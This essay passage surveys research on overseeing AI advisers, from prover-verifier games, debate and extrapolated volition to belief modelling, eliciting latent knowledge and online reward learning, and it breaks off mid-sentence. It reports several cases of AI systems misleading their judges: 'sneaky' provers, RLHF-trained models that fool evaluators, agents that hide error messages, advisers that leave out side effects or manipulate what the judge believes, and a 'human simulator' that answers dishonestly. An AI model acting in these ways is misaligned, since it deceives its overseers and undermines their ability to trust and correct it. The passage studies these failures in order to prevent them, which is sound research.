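A weaker requirement is that people can tell whether an AI's answer is right. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues found in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) that training a model only for correct answers to school maths problems could make its solutions harder to check. They therefore trained three kinds of model in repeated rounds. Small "verifiers" learned to predict whether a solution was correct, "helpful" provers learned to write correct solutions that a verifier would accept, and "sneaky" provers learned to write incorrect ones that it would also accept.

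The researchers then gave solutions to people who had limited time to check them. As training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. So the effects of training against a small model carried over to human readers for both provers. A reader who finds a solution easy to follow can't safely conclude that it came from the helpful prover.

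Making solutions checkable lowered their accuracy, a loss the researchers called a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) tries to reduce this loss by first training one model to find correct answers and then training another to rewrite its solutions in a form that a less capable system can check. Unlike Armstrong's translator, the second model works on the solution and has access to the answer, so its training has to reward it both for keeping that answer and for making the solution checkable.

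Checking a solution also requires less than passing Armstrong's exam. The official might verify every step in a calculation of programme A's effect on cancer and still know nothing about the side effect, because the calculation doesn't cover it.

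## A judgement that further facts or reflection would not change

An exam drawn from a million questions rewards an adviser for covering as many as possible, whether or not they are relevant to the official's decision. Armstrong (2017), in *Understanding the important facts*, proposes counting only the facts that would change a person's verdict. He wants people to understand whether a world contains free humans, for example, and cares much less about the air pressure in Antarctica.

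A statement is accuracy-increasing if hearing it would improve the person's understanding, as measured by the exam. A person understands the important facts about a world, real or hypothetical, if no short accuracy-increasing statement would radically change their assessment of it. In Armstrong's example, an AI describes a world and then adds that it forgot to mention that everyone there is under the influence of brain slugs. Anyone who changes their mind on hearing this had not understood the world they were judging.

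But an AI can also present a true fact in the worst possible light. It might then explain that brain slugs are a popular kind of hat in which people store backup memories. Armstrong suggests a second version, in which a person can still count as understanding if further statements that increase accuracy would undo the change in their judgement.

### Both versions applied to the official

Let v be a person's present verdict on a world, expressed as a number. Let v(s) be the verdict after hearing statement s, and v(s, t) the verdict after hearing s and then t, where t can be one statement or several. Armstrong doesn't say how large a radical change is, so call that size d. The first version is

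for every short accuracy-increasing s: |v(s) − v| ≤ d

and the second is

for every short accuracy-increasing s with |v(s) − v| > d, there is an accuracy-increasing t such that |v(s, t) − v| ≤ d

Based on the reported figures, the official values programme A at 3. One sentence about the side effect would lower her estimate to −2, a change of 5. If d is 2, she fails the first version. She also fails the second, unless some further fact would restore her original judgement.

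Programme B shows why the second version might be better. Suppose she learns that one of B's drugs is also an ingredient of rat poison, and her verdict on B falls from 1 to −4. She then learns that the dose is harmless, and her verdict returns to 1. She had judged B correctly from the start, but she counts as having understood it only under the second version.

Both versions avoid the exam's main weakness, because a side effect that affects only 100 of a million questions still counts in full if it would change her mind.

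### Short statements, their order and the last word

Without the word "short", the definition would allow a statement as long as an entire medical education, and hardly anyone would count as understanding anything. But any limit on length excludes some facts that matter. If explaining a harm takes twenty pages, the official can know nothing about it and still meet the definition.

A limit on length also lets an adviser divide a harm into pieces. Suppose A has five side effects worth −1 each instead of one worth −5. No single short statement changes her verdict by more than 1, so she passes both versions, although the five together would lower A's value from 3 to −2.

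The order of statements matters too. If the official hears about the harmless dose first, the remark about rat poison may not bother her. If she hears about the poison first, she may distrust whatever comes next. The same two facts can therefore lead her to different verdicts, and neither version specifies which order to use.

Another problem with the second version is that a reply can undo a correct change. Suppose the official hears about A's side effect and lowers her verdict to −2. She then hears A's benefit expressed as a relative reduction in deaths, which is true and new to her, and she is so impressed that her verdict returns to 3. The second version now implies that she understood A before she heard about the side effect. A third statement giving the absolute numbers might lower her verdict to −2 again, but the definition doesn't consider any statements after the reply.

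One repair would be to require a reply that no further statement could upset:

there is a t such that, for every later u: |v(s, t, u) − v| ≤ d

This removes the advantage of having the last word, but nobody could check every possible u. There might also be two replies that settle her mind in opposite ways.

Using this definition as a reward gives the adviser a reason to disclose the side effect, but also a reason to make the official less likely to change her mind. If the adviser persuades her to give the side effect a weight of only −1, hearing about it no longer changes her verdict radically. The adviser could also convince her to believe nobody else. A statement she refuses to believe doesn't improve her understanding, so it isn't accuracy-increasing and the definition ignores it, which means someone with a completely closed mind would satisfy the definition.

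### Debate before a human judge

No developer can search through every statement that might change the official's mind, but a second AI could look for the ones most likely to do so. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed such a procedure in 2018. Two AIs take turns arguing for opposite answers, and a human judge decides which one wins and earns the reward.

Debate resembles Armstrong's second version because a claim stands only if every objection to it can be answered. Suppose one AI argues for A and the other for B. The first has an incentive to leave out the side effect, but the second gains by mentioning it. If the second exaggerates the risk, the first gains by correcting the figure.

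In theory, a debate can also settle an argument too long for the judge to read. If the case for A rests on a calculation with a thousand steps, the AI arguing for B can point to the step it thinks is wrong, and the judge has to check only that one. This works only if the opponent can find the faulty step and the judge can recognise the fault.

Unlike the speakers in Armstrong's definition, debaters can say things that are false or that make the judge's understanding worse. The outcome then depends on whether she finds the correction more convincing than the falsehood. The sneaky provers' success at misleading people gives some reason for concern, but those people had no opponent to point out the errors, which a debate is meant to provide.

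Even honest debaters have no reason to mention a fact that helps neither side, such as a harm that both programmes share. Suppose A and B have another side effect, worth −4 to each. A is then worth −6 and B −3, so the official would do better to fund neither. If neither debater mentions it, she could correctly choose B over A and still fail Armstrong's test for each programme.

### Informed preference

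Armstrong defines understanding, but a similar idea can define preference. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show from their true preferences. True preferences are close to Arneson's "ideally considered" ones and also require full information, careful reasoning and a suitable state of mind. The official shows a preference for A by approving it, but her true preference is for B.

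This works well for her because she has made a factual mistake about how to get what she already wants. *On the limits of idealized values*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, lists several kinds of error, and only one of its examples is clearly of this type. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but he doesn't know that it is a simple robot that feels nothing. Learning this would be enough to correct his mistake.

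The other cases are harder. Betty feels strongly about a cause, but would reject the feeling if she knew it came from a desire to impress a friend. Denny is about to buy a grand piano. He knows the money could save several lives, and he would donate it if he imagined those lives more vividly. Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. She needs to resolve this conflict, and learning more facts about the cities might not be enough.

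Some philosophers have objected that people who ground value in a person's own desires have no good reason to idealise those desires. Carlsmith considers two reasons for giving the idealised person full information. The person would make no mistakes about means, and would have nothing left to learn about the world. But if people can't work out from facts what to want for its own sake, knowing all the facts won't help them do so. A definition meant to help Betty, Denny and Francene therefore has to include some kind of reflection.

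### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a definition of preference require a judgement that further facts or reflection would not change. It starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Handing him box A would give him what he asked for without helping him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition is for box B.

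He then extends the idea from one fact to a person's whole outlook, and from one person to humanity. He proposes that an AI should begin from what people would wish for if they were changed in four ways.

| If people… | What changes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| knew more | Their factual beliefs | Fred learns which box holds the diamond |
| thought faster | The time and ability they have for reasoning | After another week's thought, someone finds a much simpler way to reach a banana |
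| were more who they wished they were | Their character | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but hopes to outgrow hatred |
| had grown up further together | The influence of other people | Nobody's volition comes from deciding everything alone in a padded cell |

The AI should act where these imagined wishes converge, and leave options open where they don't. The strength and clarity of a wish count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a strong and clear preference held by 10% of people might block a weak and confused one held by 60%. People's wishes also govern the procedure itself, so if Fred would not want a certain desire to count towards his volition, the AI should leave it out.

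Yudkowsky uses three informal measures of how far to trust the result. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolation is. Muddle is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone would reject a banana if given one and complain if not given one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The official's preference for B is at a short distance, because she would agree with it as soon as someone told her about the side effect. If the distance were long, she would find her own volition incomprehensible.

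His original rules therefore made it easier for distant selves to prevent something than to demand it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that, after a very long extrapolation, our idealised selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot follow now. That might justify protecting existing cheesecakes, but it would not justify filling people's lives with more of them. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, the AI was to stop or call a programmer rather than guess.

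Two days after writing this, Yudkowsky decided that the rules about influence were part of what would make a place pleasant to live in, rather than part of the AI's starting instructions. The starting procedure only has to be good enough to work out which procedure people would want instead, and it could then rewrite or replace itself. But he admits that different acceptable starting points might lead to different final procedures.

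He also doesn't specify the central calculation. The AI takes a description of Fred's brain, does "something complicated", and produces Fred's volition. So a developer couldn't write the goal as a reward function, even though the proposal describes it in some detail.

### Christiano's construction

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to supply an exact definition. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying an AI's goal by way of a process that would find the right goal. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses the general form as

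U(w) = how good I would judge world w to be, after an idealised process of reflection

Christiano's version defines the process as a mathematical object. His summary in *formalizing value extrapolation* and the discussion below it give the main steps.

1. Collect detailed measurements of one person's brain. Define H as the mathematical model that a search through possible models would select as the explanation of those measurements.
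2. Define T, an idealised computer with unlimited memory and no limit on its calculations. This is easier than it sounds, because a standard definition of a Turing machine, or of a programming language running with unlimited memory, would do.
3. Connect the two, so that H can type instructions into T and read the results. H might first create a pleasant place to work, then a community of colleagues, made from copies of itself or from simulations of worlds like Earth.
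4. Let H and the community deliberate for as long as they like about what the AI should do. They finally output a number.
5. Define U as that number, and build an AI that acts to make U as large as possible.

An AI in the real world can affect a number produced by imaginary people because those people have enough computing power to simulate the AI and watch how it reasons. They can decide to output a high number if it behaves well and a low number if it doesn't. An AI that understands this has a reason to behave as they would want.

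Nobody has to run the simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), though sceptical of the proposal, compares U to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2^100, which is easy to define and extremely hard to calculate. A definition can be exact even if nobody knows the answer. An AI could still make good guesses about U. For instance, people can predict that H would object to torture, so an AI that reasons as well as people should be able to predict it too.

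If H is a model of the health official made before she met her adviser, the adviser can't raise U by changing what she wants, because U depends on measurements of her brain that already exist. This is an advantage over the definitions in earlier sections. The adviser can also predict that she would count the side effect against A, so it should recommend B.

### Whether the construction would work

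One reader of *formalizing value extrapolation* questioned whether an AI could make even the easy guesses. Suppose the definition replaced the brain measurements with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. A search with unlimited computing power could still recover them, so U would be just as exact. But the AI could no longer learn from the definition alone that torture is bad. Raw brain measurements might be almost as uninformative to an AI with ordinary computing power. The reply was that the AI could use people's understanding of one another, or ask them. The reader doubted this too, because it wasn't clear what the AI would ask, or how people could answer without a formal definition of torture.

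An AI that finds U hard to estimate might also begin by seizing resources to calculate it, and destroy things people value before learning that they value them. Another participant thought that an AI clever enough to take over the world for this purpose would also see that it should not destroy the world in the process, and worried more that the AI would never manage to do anything.

If the person in the simulation ran an infinite loop, the computer could hang forever. A time limit of, say, a million years per calculation would prevent this, but Christiano ultimately wants the person to be able to run calculations of any length. One reader thought that someone shut in a box for life to answer a moral question might become resentful or mentally ill and give a wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person could build a comfortable environment and a community, but he agreed that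 values could change in other ways. For example, someone who discovered that they existed only in a hypothetical situation might start to care more about hypothetical people. A later commenter warned that a person with so much power might procrastinate indefinitely, or start with an attractive simulated companion and end up pursuing nothing but pleasure. Small early choices about the surroundings could also have large effects on later ones.

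If people's values are largely selfish, the simulated deliberators might also direct the AI to serve their own interests instead of those of the person whose brain they came from.

Fixing the brain measurements doesn't rule out all manipulation either. If the deliberators simulate the AI, it might influence them through the simulation and get them to output a number that is easy to increase. One participant answered that the deliberators should keep the AI out until they know how to study it safely, but this protects them only if they are careful enough.

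*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that choices about the model H are moral choices. A developer might leave out hunger because it makes people less charitable and less able to reason. But the capacity to suffer from hunger may be part of what makes people care about others. Whoever builds H has to decide whether to include it, and over centuries of simulated thought that decision could greatly affect the result.

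In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano claims that the goal he defines was, to his knowledge, the first exact one that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction. He did not think that he had solved the problem of controlling AI.

### When to stop reflecting

Suppose the official's idealised self starts with a weight of −5 for the side effect but minds it less as she reflects, so that the weight moves towards zero by 0.5 a year. After five years, A is worth 0.5 to her and B is worth 1, so she still prefers B. After six years they are equal, and after seven she prefers A. Her "true" preference therefore depends on when the reflection ends.

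*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* complains that Christiano has replaced a question about right and wrong with one about how long to run a simulation, on which people have much weaker intuitions. Stuart Armstrong, who has criticised this kind of extrapolation for years, has also warned that the stopping conditions may determine the values. The official's views may eventually settle down, after which extra time would make no difference, but that is a prediction about her psychology, and the definition doesn't guarantee it.

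Carlsmith finds that any stopping point seems arbitrary. If the standard is what ten copies of him would conclude after a thousand years, he wonders why it isn't a hundred copies and a billion years. He could also add more copies to check every step, and others to check the checkers. For a practical decision, it would be enough to find advisers wiser than he is now. But if the output is supposed to define what is good for him, the definition will include any mistake that a longer process would have caught.

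### Small steps to a strange place

The official might approve of the next change every year, yet her first-year self might still reject her eighth-year self. Her first-year self thinks a weight of −4.5 is reasonable, her second-year self thinks the same of −4, and so on until the eighth year, when the weight is −1.

Carlsmith imagines a version of himself, galaxy Joe, with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons he cannot explain to Carlsmith, and he doesn't think the patterns are conscious. He says that choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. By assumption, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe. He asks whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has simply become an alien.

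Galaxy Joe's own approval of the process is weak evidence. Someone brainwashed into wanting as many paperclips as possible might also believe afterwards that the brainwashing had helped them see the truth.

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* tries to exclude such cases by allowing a person to hear more arguments only "so long as the arguments weren't hacking my brain". This requires some way of recognising a hack. Carlsmith considers a test much like Armstrong's sign of excessive influence, which asks whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. But this test would also flag the way people come to love whichever town they grew up in, which few would call brainwashing, and it could miss a harmful idea that persuades because of its content.

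One commenter on Carlsmith's essay defended small steps as a useful method. People could first remove the obvious dangers, such as the risk of extinction, and then trust their safer selves to choose the next improvement. Carlsmith agreed that this was reasonable. But the commenter conceded that the method becomes less useful after the first few steps, and that even the first steps involve value judgements, since they can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

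### Idealised selves that disagree

The official could also go through the same process in different ways. Suppose she reads one book about patients' dignity and another about saving as many lives as possible. If the first book she reads shapes how she reads the second, two versions of her could know exactly the same things and choose different programmes. Carlsmith gives the example of a novel, free of falsehoods and logical errors, that turns altruists into egoists. An altruist has to decide whether their idealised self would read it, and the answer might determine whether that self is an altruist or an egoist.

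She could choose the procedure herself, but she may be as undecided about procedures as she is about programmes. She might also choose badly, for example by settling on certain beliefs early and refusing to learn more. If her idealised self chooses instead, someone must first decide how to idealise her. Carlsmith compares this to using the best voting system to choose the best voting system.

He takes two replies seriously. The first is that different procedures might converge on roughly the same values. The second is that even if they don't, it might not matter much, because they could still agree on a great deal. He doubts, for example, that many of his possible idealised selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible. Yudkowsky's proposal, under which the AI acts where wishes cohere, relies on a similar hope. Nearly every version of the official who learns about the side effect and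 keeps roughly her present values will choose B. The versions disagree only after their values have changed a great deal, or when a programme forces a trade-off between lives and dignity.

But Carlsmith thinks that even perfect agreement would not oblige a person to obey. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self, along with the parts of him that produced it. On this view, idealised selves are advisers, and people have to choose which to follow. Carlsmith most readily trusts a "ghost" of himself that can travel anywhere and see the effects of his actions, but can't understand anything that he couldn't. The official's ghost would only have to visit the patients who suffer A's side effect.

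## Modelling what the judge believes

Calculating what an idealised official would want is hard. A less ambitious approach is to take the judgement she actually makes and work out what she thought she was judging. If she approves programme A believing that it has no side effect, her approval is evidence about programmes without side effects, not evidence that she would accept the real A.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which an AI had to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. Judges who watched videos of the hand sometimes gave positive feedback when it was only in front of the ball. A learner that takes this feedback at face value will reward the AI for holding its hand there. A learner that accounts for the judges' belief that they had seen a grasp can reward grasping instead. It needs a belief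 model, which is a formal account of what a judge thinks happened, given what the judge saw.

### Judges who see only part of events

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, add beliefs to the usual choice formula. The judge sees an observation o, such as a briefing, and gives a probability B(s | o) to each course of events s that might lie behind it. If G(s) is what s is really worth to the judge, the observation looks worth

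G_obs(o) = sum over all s of B(s | o) × G(s)

The judge then chooses by the usual formula, but with G_obs in place of the true reward G. Standard training has no term for beliefs, so it learns G_obs as if it were G and favours whichever policy looks best to the judge.

A course of events can look better than it is (overestimation) or worse than it is (underestimation). Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, comparing the policy that training produces with the truly best one:

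- **Deceptive inflation:** the trained policy causes more overestimation on average, and it looks better to the judge.
- **Overjustification:** the trained policy causes less underestimation on average, but it is really worse.

An adviser that leaves out A's side effect commits deceptive inflation. The official thinks A is worth 3 when it is worth −2, an overestimate of 5. If the adviser had disclosed the side effect, the official would have picked B and would not have overestimated its value.

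To illustrate overjustification, suppose that only B is on offer and the official thinks there is a 20% chance that it has an unreported side effect as bad as A's. B looks worth 0 to her, although it is really worth 1. The adviser could commission a safety study that removes her doubts but uses up half of B's benefit. B would then both be worth 0.5 and look worth 0.5, so training on her approval favours the study even though it leaves her worse off. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

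They prove that at least one of these failures must occur if the policy that looks best is not truly best and the truly best policy does not look best. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. The trained policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so it must have a larger gap between appearance and reality. This gap is the average overestimation minus the average underestimation, so it can grow only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result quantitatively: the gap must grow by at least as much as the judge really loses. In the official's case, the gap grows by 5 and she loses 3.

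The proof does not require the AI to intend to deceive anyone or the judge to be foolish, although a perfect reasoner who knew the AI's exact policy would avoid the problem. For example, an official who knew how often her adviser leaves out side effects could allow for its silence by the right amount on average. Lang and colleagues regard this case as unrealistic.

Training can go wrong if the judge is too suspicious or not suspicious enough. In one of the paper's toy examples, an agent installs software and can hide the error messages from a failed installation. If the judge sees a log without errors and thinks it unlikely that any were hidden, the agent learns to hide them. In another example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log unless the agent prints a long report that the judge would rather not read. If the judge suspects that a log with no trace of the installation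 means the agent skipped it, the agent can learn to print the report. In the example of the official, leaving out A's side effect gains nothing once she gives the side effect a 40% chance, because A then looks worth 1, the same as B.

### Recovering the weight of the side effect

The official's suspicions also provide information about what she wants. The table shows how they affect her choices.

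| Chance she gives the side effect | A looks worth | A's lead over B | How often she picks A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 3 | 2 | 88% |
| 20% | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 100% | −2 | −3 | 5% |

If she believes the side effect cannot happen, she picks A 88% of the time, however much she would mind it. Weights of −5, −500 and +5 all predict this figure, so the data contain no information about the weight.

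Now suppose a colleague warns her that such briefings sometimes omit side effects, and she gives this one a 20% chance. She picks A 73% of the time, so its lead over B has fallen by 1. A learner that knows about the 20% can solve

0.2 × weight = −1

and get −5. It has found out how much the side effect matters to her before anyone has told her that A has it.

But the answer depends on the 20%, which the learner can't infer from her choices. A 10% chance and a weight of −10 would also produce the 73%. So would a 50% chance and a weight of −2, and that weight would make A and B equally good. This is a simple example of the impossibility result about inferring preferences from behaviour. The belief model supplies the missing assumption, and if it is wrong, the inferred preference may be wrong too.

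Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the belief model cause only small errors in the inferred reward, provided that an exact belief model would have left no ambiguity. If the judge gives the side effect a 20% chance and the learner assumes she gives it 25%, the learner infers a weight of −4 and still ranks B above A. How small the errors have to be depends on how strongly the belief affects her choices. Suppose she gives the side effect a 1% chance, which lowers A's lead by only 0.05. A learner that assumes 3% infers a weight of about −1.7 and ranks A above B. She would also have to make tens of thousands of comparisons before anyone could reliably detect such a small effect on her choices.

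The developers could ask her what chance she gave the side effect, but people can't always report their own judgements reliably. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's preferences between unfamiliar texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Someone who doesn't notice that her choice has changed may not remember what she believed when she made it. The adviser could also reassure her until she gives the side effect only a 4% chance. If the learner still assumes 20%, the inferred weight shrinks to −1 and A wins again.

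Lang and colleagues tested the method on four versions of their software examples, with a simulated judge whose beliefs the learner knew exactly. Standard training never found the best policy, while the learner that took beliefs into account found it in three of the four. In the fourth, the agent still learned to hide errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent has switched off error messages, so the judge's choices can't show how she values each case. The theory predicted the same kind of ambiguity in one of the three successes, and the researchers attribute that success to luck. They also describe a case in which a reward that fits the feedback perfectly leads to worse behaviour than ignoring the judge's beliefs would.

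### The judge's concepts

Nobody forms probabilities over every possible course of events. Lang and Forré therefore assume that people think in terms of features, such as how well a programme prevents cancer. Each course of events has a list of true feature strengths, λ. Each observation has a list of the strengths that the judge believes are present, ε. The judge also has a list of weights, R, for how much each feature matters, and

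true worth = λ · R
judged worth = ε · R

where the dot means multiplying each strength by its weight and adding up the results.

The features are listed in the order (effect on cancer, side effect), and the official's weights on them are (1, −5). Programme A's true features are (3, 1) and B's are (1, 0). After reading the short briefing, she believes A's are (3, 0), or (3, 0.2) if she is wary.

A learner that knows λ and ε can search for weights that match her judgements. Ambiguity remains if some change to the weights would leave all her judgements the same but alter the true worth of something that could happen. This happens when she trusts the short briefing, because the second number is then 0 in everything she judges, and her judgements are consistent with any weight for the side effect.

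If the weights could take any values, the ambiguity vanishes exactly when the true strengths of every possible course of events can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the believed ones. The wary official passes this test for A, because

(3, 1) = 5 × (3, 0.2) − 12 × (1, 0)

She judges the first programme on the right to be worth 2 and the second to be worth 1, so the real A must be worth 5 × 2 − 12 × 1 = −2. (Like the main part of the paper, this calculation assumes that she can state what each programme is worth to her. Choices between two programmes give only the differences.)

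A learner can therefore recover the right preference from someone who is mistaken about what she is judging. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a person evaluates four blocks of code and misses a security hole in one of them. Since she sees no security holes in any of the code, the learner can't rule out a reward function that favours them. If she also evaluates a fifth block and spots a hole in it, the learner can rule that function out, even though she still misjudges the earlier block. The official could likewise judge another programme that openly reports the same side effect.

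Knowing something about the weights in advance also helps. In another example, a learner needs a child's opinions of four stories to find out how much she likes scariness, moral lessons and two other features. If the learner already knows that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree, three are enough.

### A model that covers the true one

Developers are unlikely to know the official's concepts exactly, let alone what she believes about each of them. Lang and Forré therefore look for a weaker requirement. One belief model covers a second if, for any weights in the second, the first has weights that give the same true worth to every course of events and the same judged worth to every observation.

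Suppose the official thinks in terms of "harm", which for her means nausea plus twice the bleeding. A model that lists nausea and bleeding separately covers hers, because it can give bleeding twice the weight of nausea. The developer doesn't have to know that she combines them. But the learner has two weights to find instead of one. If nausea and bleeding always occur in the same proportion in the programmes she judges, the learner can tell from her choices how much she minds harm, but can't work out the two weights separately. A covering model always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one. Lang and Forré prove that if it leaves none, the learner will infer the right worth for everything without knowing the true model.

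They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI system. The system wouldn't need to share the official's concepts, as long as each of hers was a weighted sum of its own. Applying the same weighted sums to the system's account of what she believes would also have to give her actual beliefs. Work on sparse autoencoders, a technique for finding human-readable features inside language models, gives some reason to hope that such sums exist. But the proposal is preliminary, and evidence that a system represents harm doesn't show that it also represents a particular official's mistaken beliefs about it.

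Li and colleagues criticise earlier belief models because someone has to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which doesn't work for open-ended tasks in ordinary language. A covering model might avoid some of this labour, but until someone builds one, the exact results apply mainly to toy examples.

### Whether training on approval misleads people

Lang and colleagues prove that policies that maximise approval can mislead judges, but the proof doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such policies. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to find out by testing people before and after a model's training.

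In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own tests. Each task had 250 questions.

They trained the reading model in two ways, one using a reward model that imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments for this task, and the other using a reward model based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly relied on a few simple tests. The table gives the results. A false positive is a wrong answer that a person accepts as correct.

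| Training | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | False positives, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers became barely more accurate. With the task-specific reward, people judging the reading answers did worse than chance. The judges made no less effort, since the readers used the full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, and the trained programming model wrote tangled programs that passed the students' tests but failed others. When the researchers trained models on actual correctness instead, the wrong answers misled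 people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the reading task. The code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, the model couldn't have worked out the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models didn't receive the passages, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. In a rerun of the original setup, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

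Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model, full passages for both the model and the reward model, and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages as before, it learned very little, but accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or the other two settings.

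*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that many companies can't afford to train on long passages. They also say they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model on purpose, because real judges don't have time to check long documents either. A commenter objected that the original paper had presented its setup as standard practice.

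A reward model that never sees the passage is an extreme case of a judge who sees only part of events, so the original result is roughly what Lang and colleagues' theory would lead us to expect. It is weak evidence about training in which the reward model can see the passage. The programming result is less affected. The code cut off about a third of the problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. That leaves ten students and one small model as the better evidence from this study. (The critics accept that companies training on their users' own feedback have produced misleading systems in practice.)

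### Asking the AI what it knows

If the adviser knows about the side effect, developers might not need to model the official's beliefs. They could instead train the adviser to answer her questions honestly, so that she judges the programme as it really is. In 2021 Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) called the problem of how to do this "eliciting latent knowledge", where "latent" means hidden from the person asking.

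Information can be hidden even from someone who has all the data. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that sends its laser measurements to a human operator. The operator receives every measurement but can't interpret them, while the drone can use them to estimate the size and shape of nearby objects. An honest answer in ordinary language would help the operator where more measurements wouldn't.

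ARC's researchers contrasted two ways a trained AI might answer questions. A direct translator reports what the AI believes, in terms a person can understand. A human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the available evidence. Suppose the developers train the adviser on questions about side effects and reward it when its answer matches their records.

| Side effect | Direct translator | Human simulator | Reward |
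| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the briefing | "Yes" | "Yes" | Both earn it |
| Missing from the briefing, but in hospital records the developers have | "Yes" | "Yes" | Both earn it |
| Known only to the adviser | "Yes" | "No" | Developers can't check |

The two differ only in the last row, which is the one that matters to the official and the one the developers can't train on. Adding more questions from the first two rows won't help. If the developers' records contain mistakes, the simulator does better because it learns to repeat them. Translation may also be the harder skill if the adviser's concepts are very different from hers.

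Friedl and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They represent the AI's surroundings as a diagram of causes and effects, and they count an AI as honest if it reports its own beliefs, even if those beliefs are false. Training can reward answers based only on what the developers can observe. According to the theorem, a training method that depends only on the AI's behaviour can't guarantee an honest AI, even if all feedback during training is correct. Such a method can't prefer an honest AI to one that simulates the evaluation if both perform as well as possible under all conditions.

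That result is about guarantees, so it doesn't show that human simulators are likely. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine the AI's internal workings or make honesty more probable without ensuring it.

There is some evidence that language models have knowledge to elicit. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites research in which models could estimate whether their own answers were right, and in which researchers found patterns related to truth in the models' internal activity without using labelled answers. The paper's own method is to train a model on judgements from evaluators of varying quality, along with information about how good each evaluator is. In use, the model answers as if for an ideal evaluator. The developers hope it will then draw on what it knows, but an ideal evaluator is better than any in the training data, so they have to trust the model to extend the pattern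 correctly.

To measure progress in eliciting hidden knowledge, researchers need models whose secrets they already know. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trains models to use a fact, such as the user's gender or a secret word, while denying that they know it. Another model then tries to guess the fact using elicitation techniques. The models and code are public, so other researchers can compare their own methods.

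Methods that uncover planted secrets may not uncover what a model learns in ordinary training. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity to catch flawed programs. It had been almost perfect on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write such programs, but it did little better than chance on the team's own programming model, which nobody had told to mislead anyone.

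## Learning a preference without being able to steer the answer

Belief models and honest question-answering both aim to read the official's wishes correctly from the evidence. But an adviser that is still learning what she wants while it works for her can also change the evidence. Developers can avoid this by finishing the reward function before they train the AI on it. An AI that learns and acts at the same time can benefit from learning one reward function rather than another, because some are easier to satisfy. Suppose the adviser has to find out whether the official wants programme A or programme B, and then deliver it. If A is easier to set up, the adviser does better if she turns out to want A.

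In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) ask whether such an AI is learning at all, since it might just be picking the reward function that suits it. They set aside the question of whether it learns the right one.

### From histories to reward functions

A history is the full sequence of an AI's actions and observations. Armstrong and colleagues define a learning process as any rule that takes a history h and assigns a probability P(R | h) to each candidate reward function R. This definition is broad enough to cover both an AI that asks its user a question and an AI that writes the answer on the ground itself and then treats what it wrote as the truth. The second example comes from *Learning and manipulating learning*.

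The AI's score for a history depends on the reward function it ends up with:
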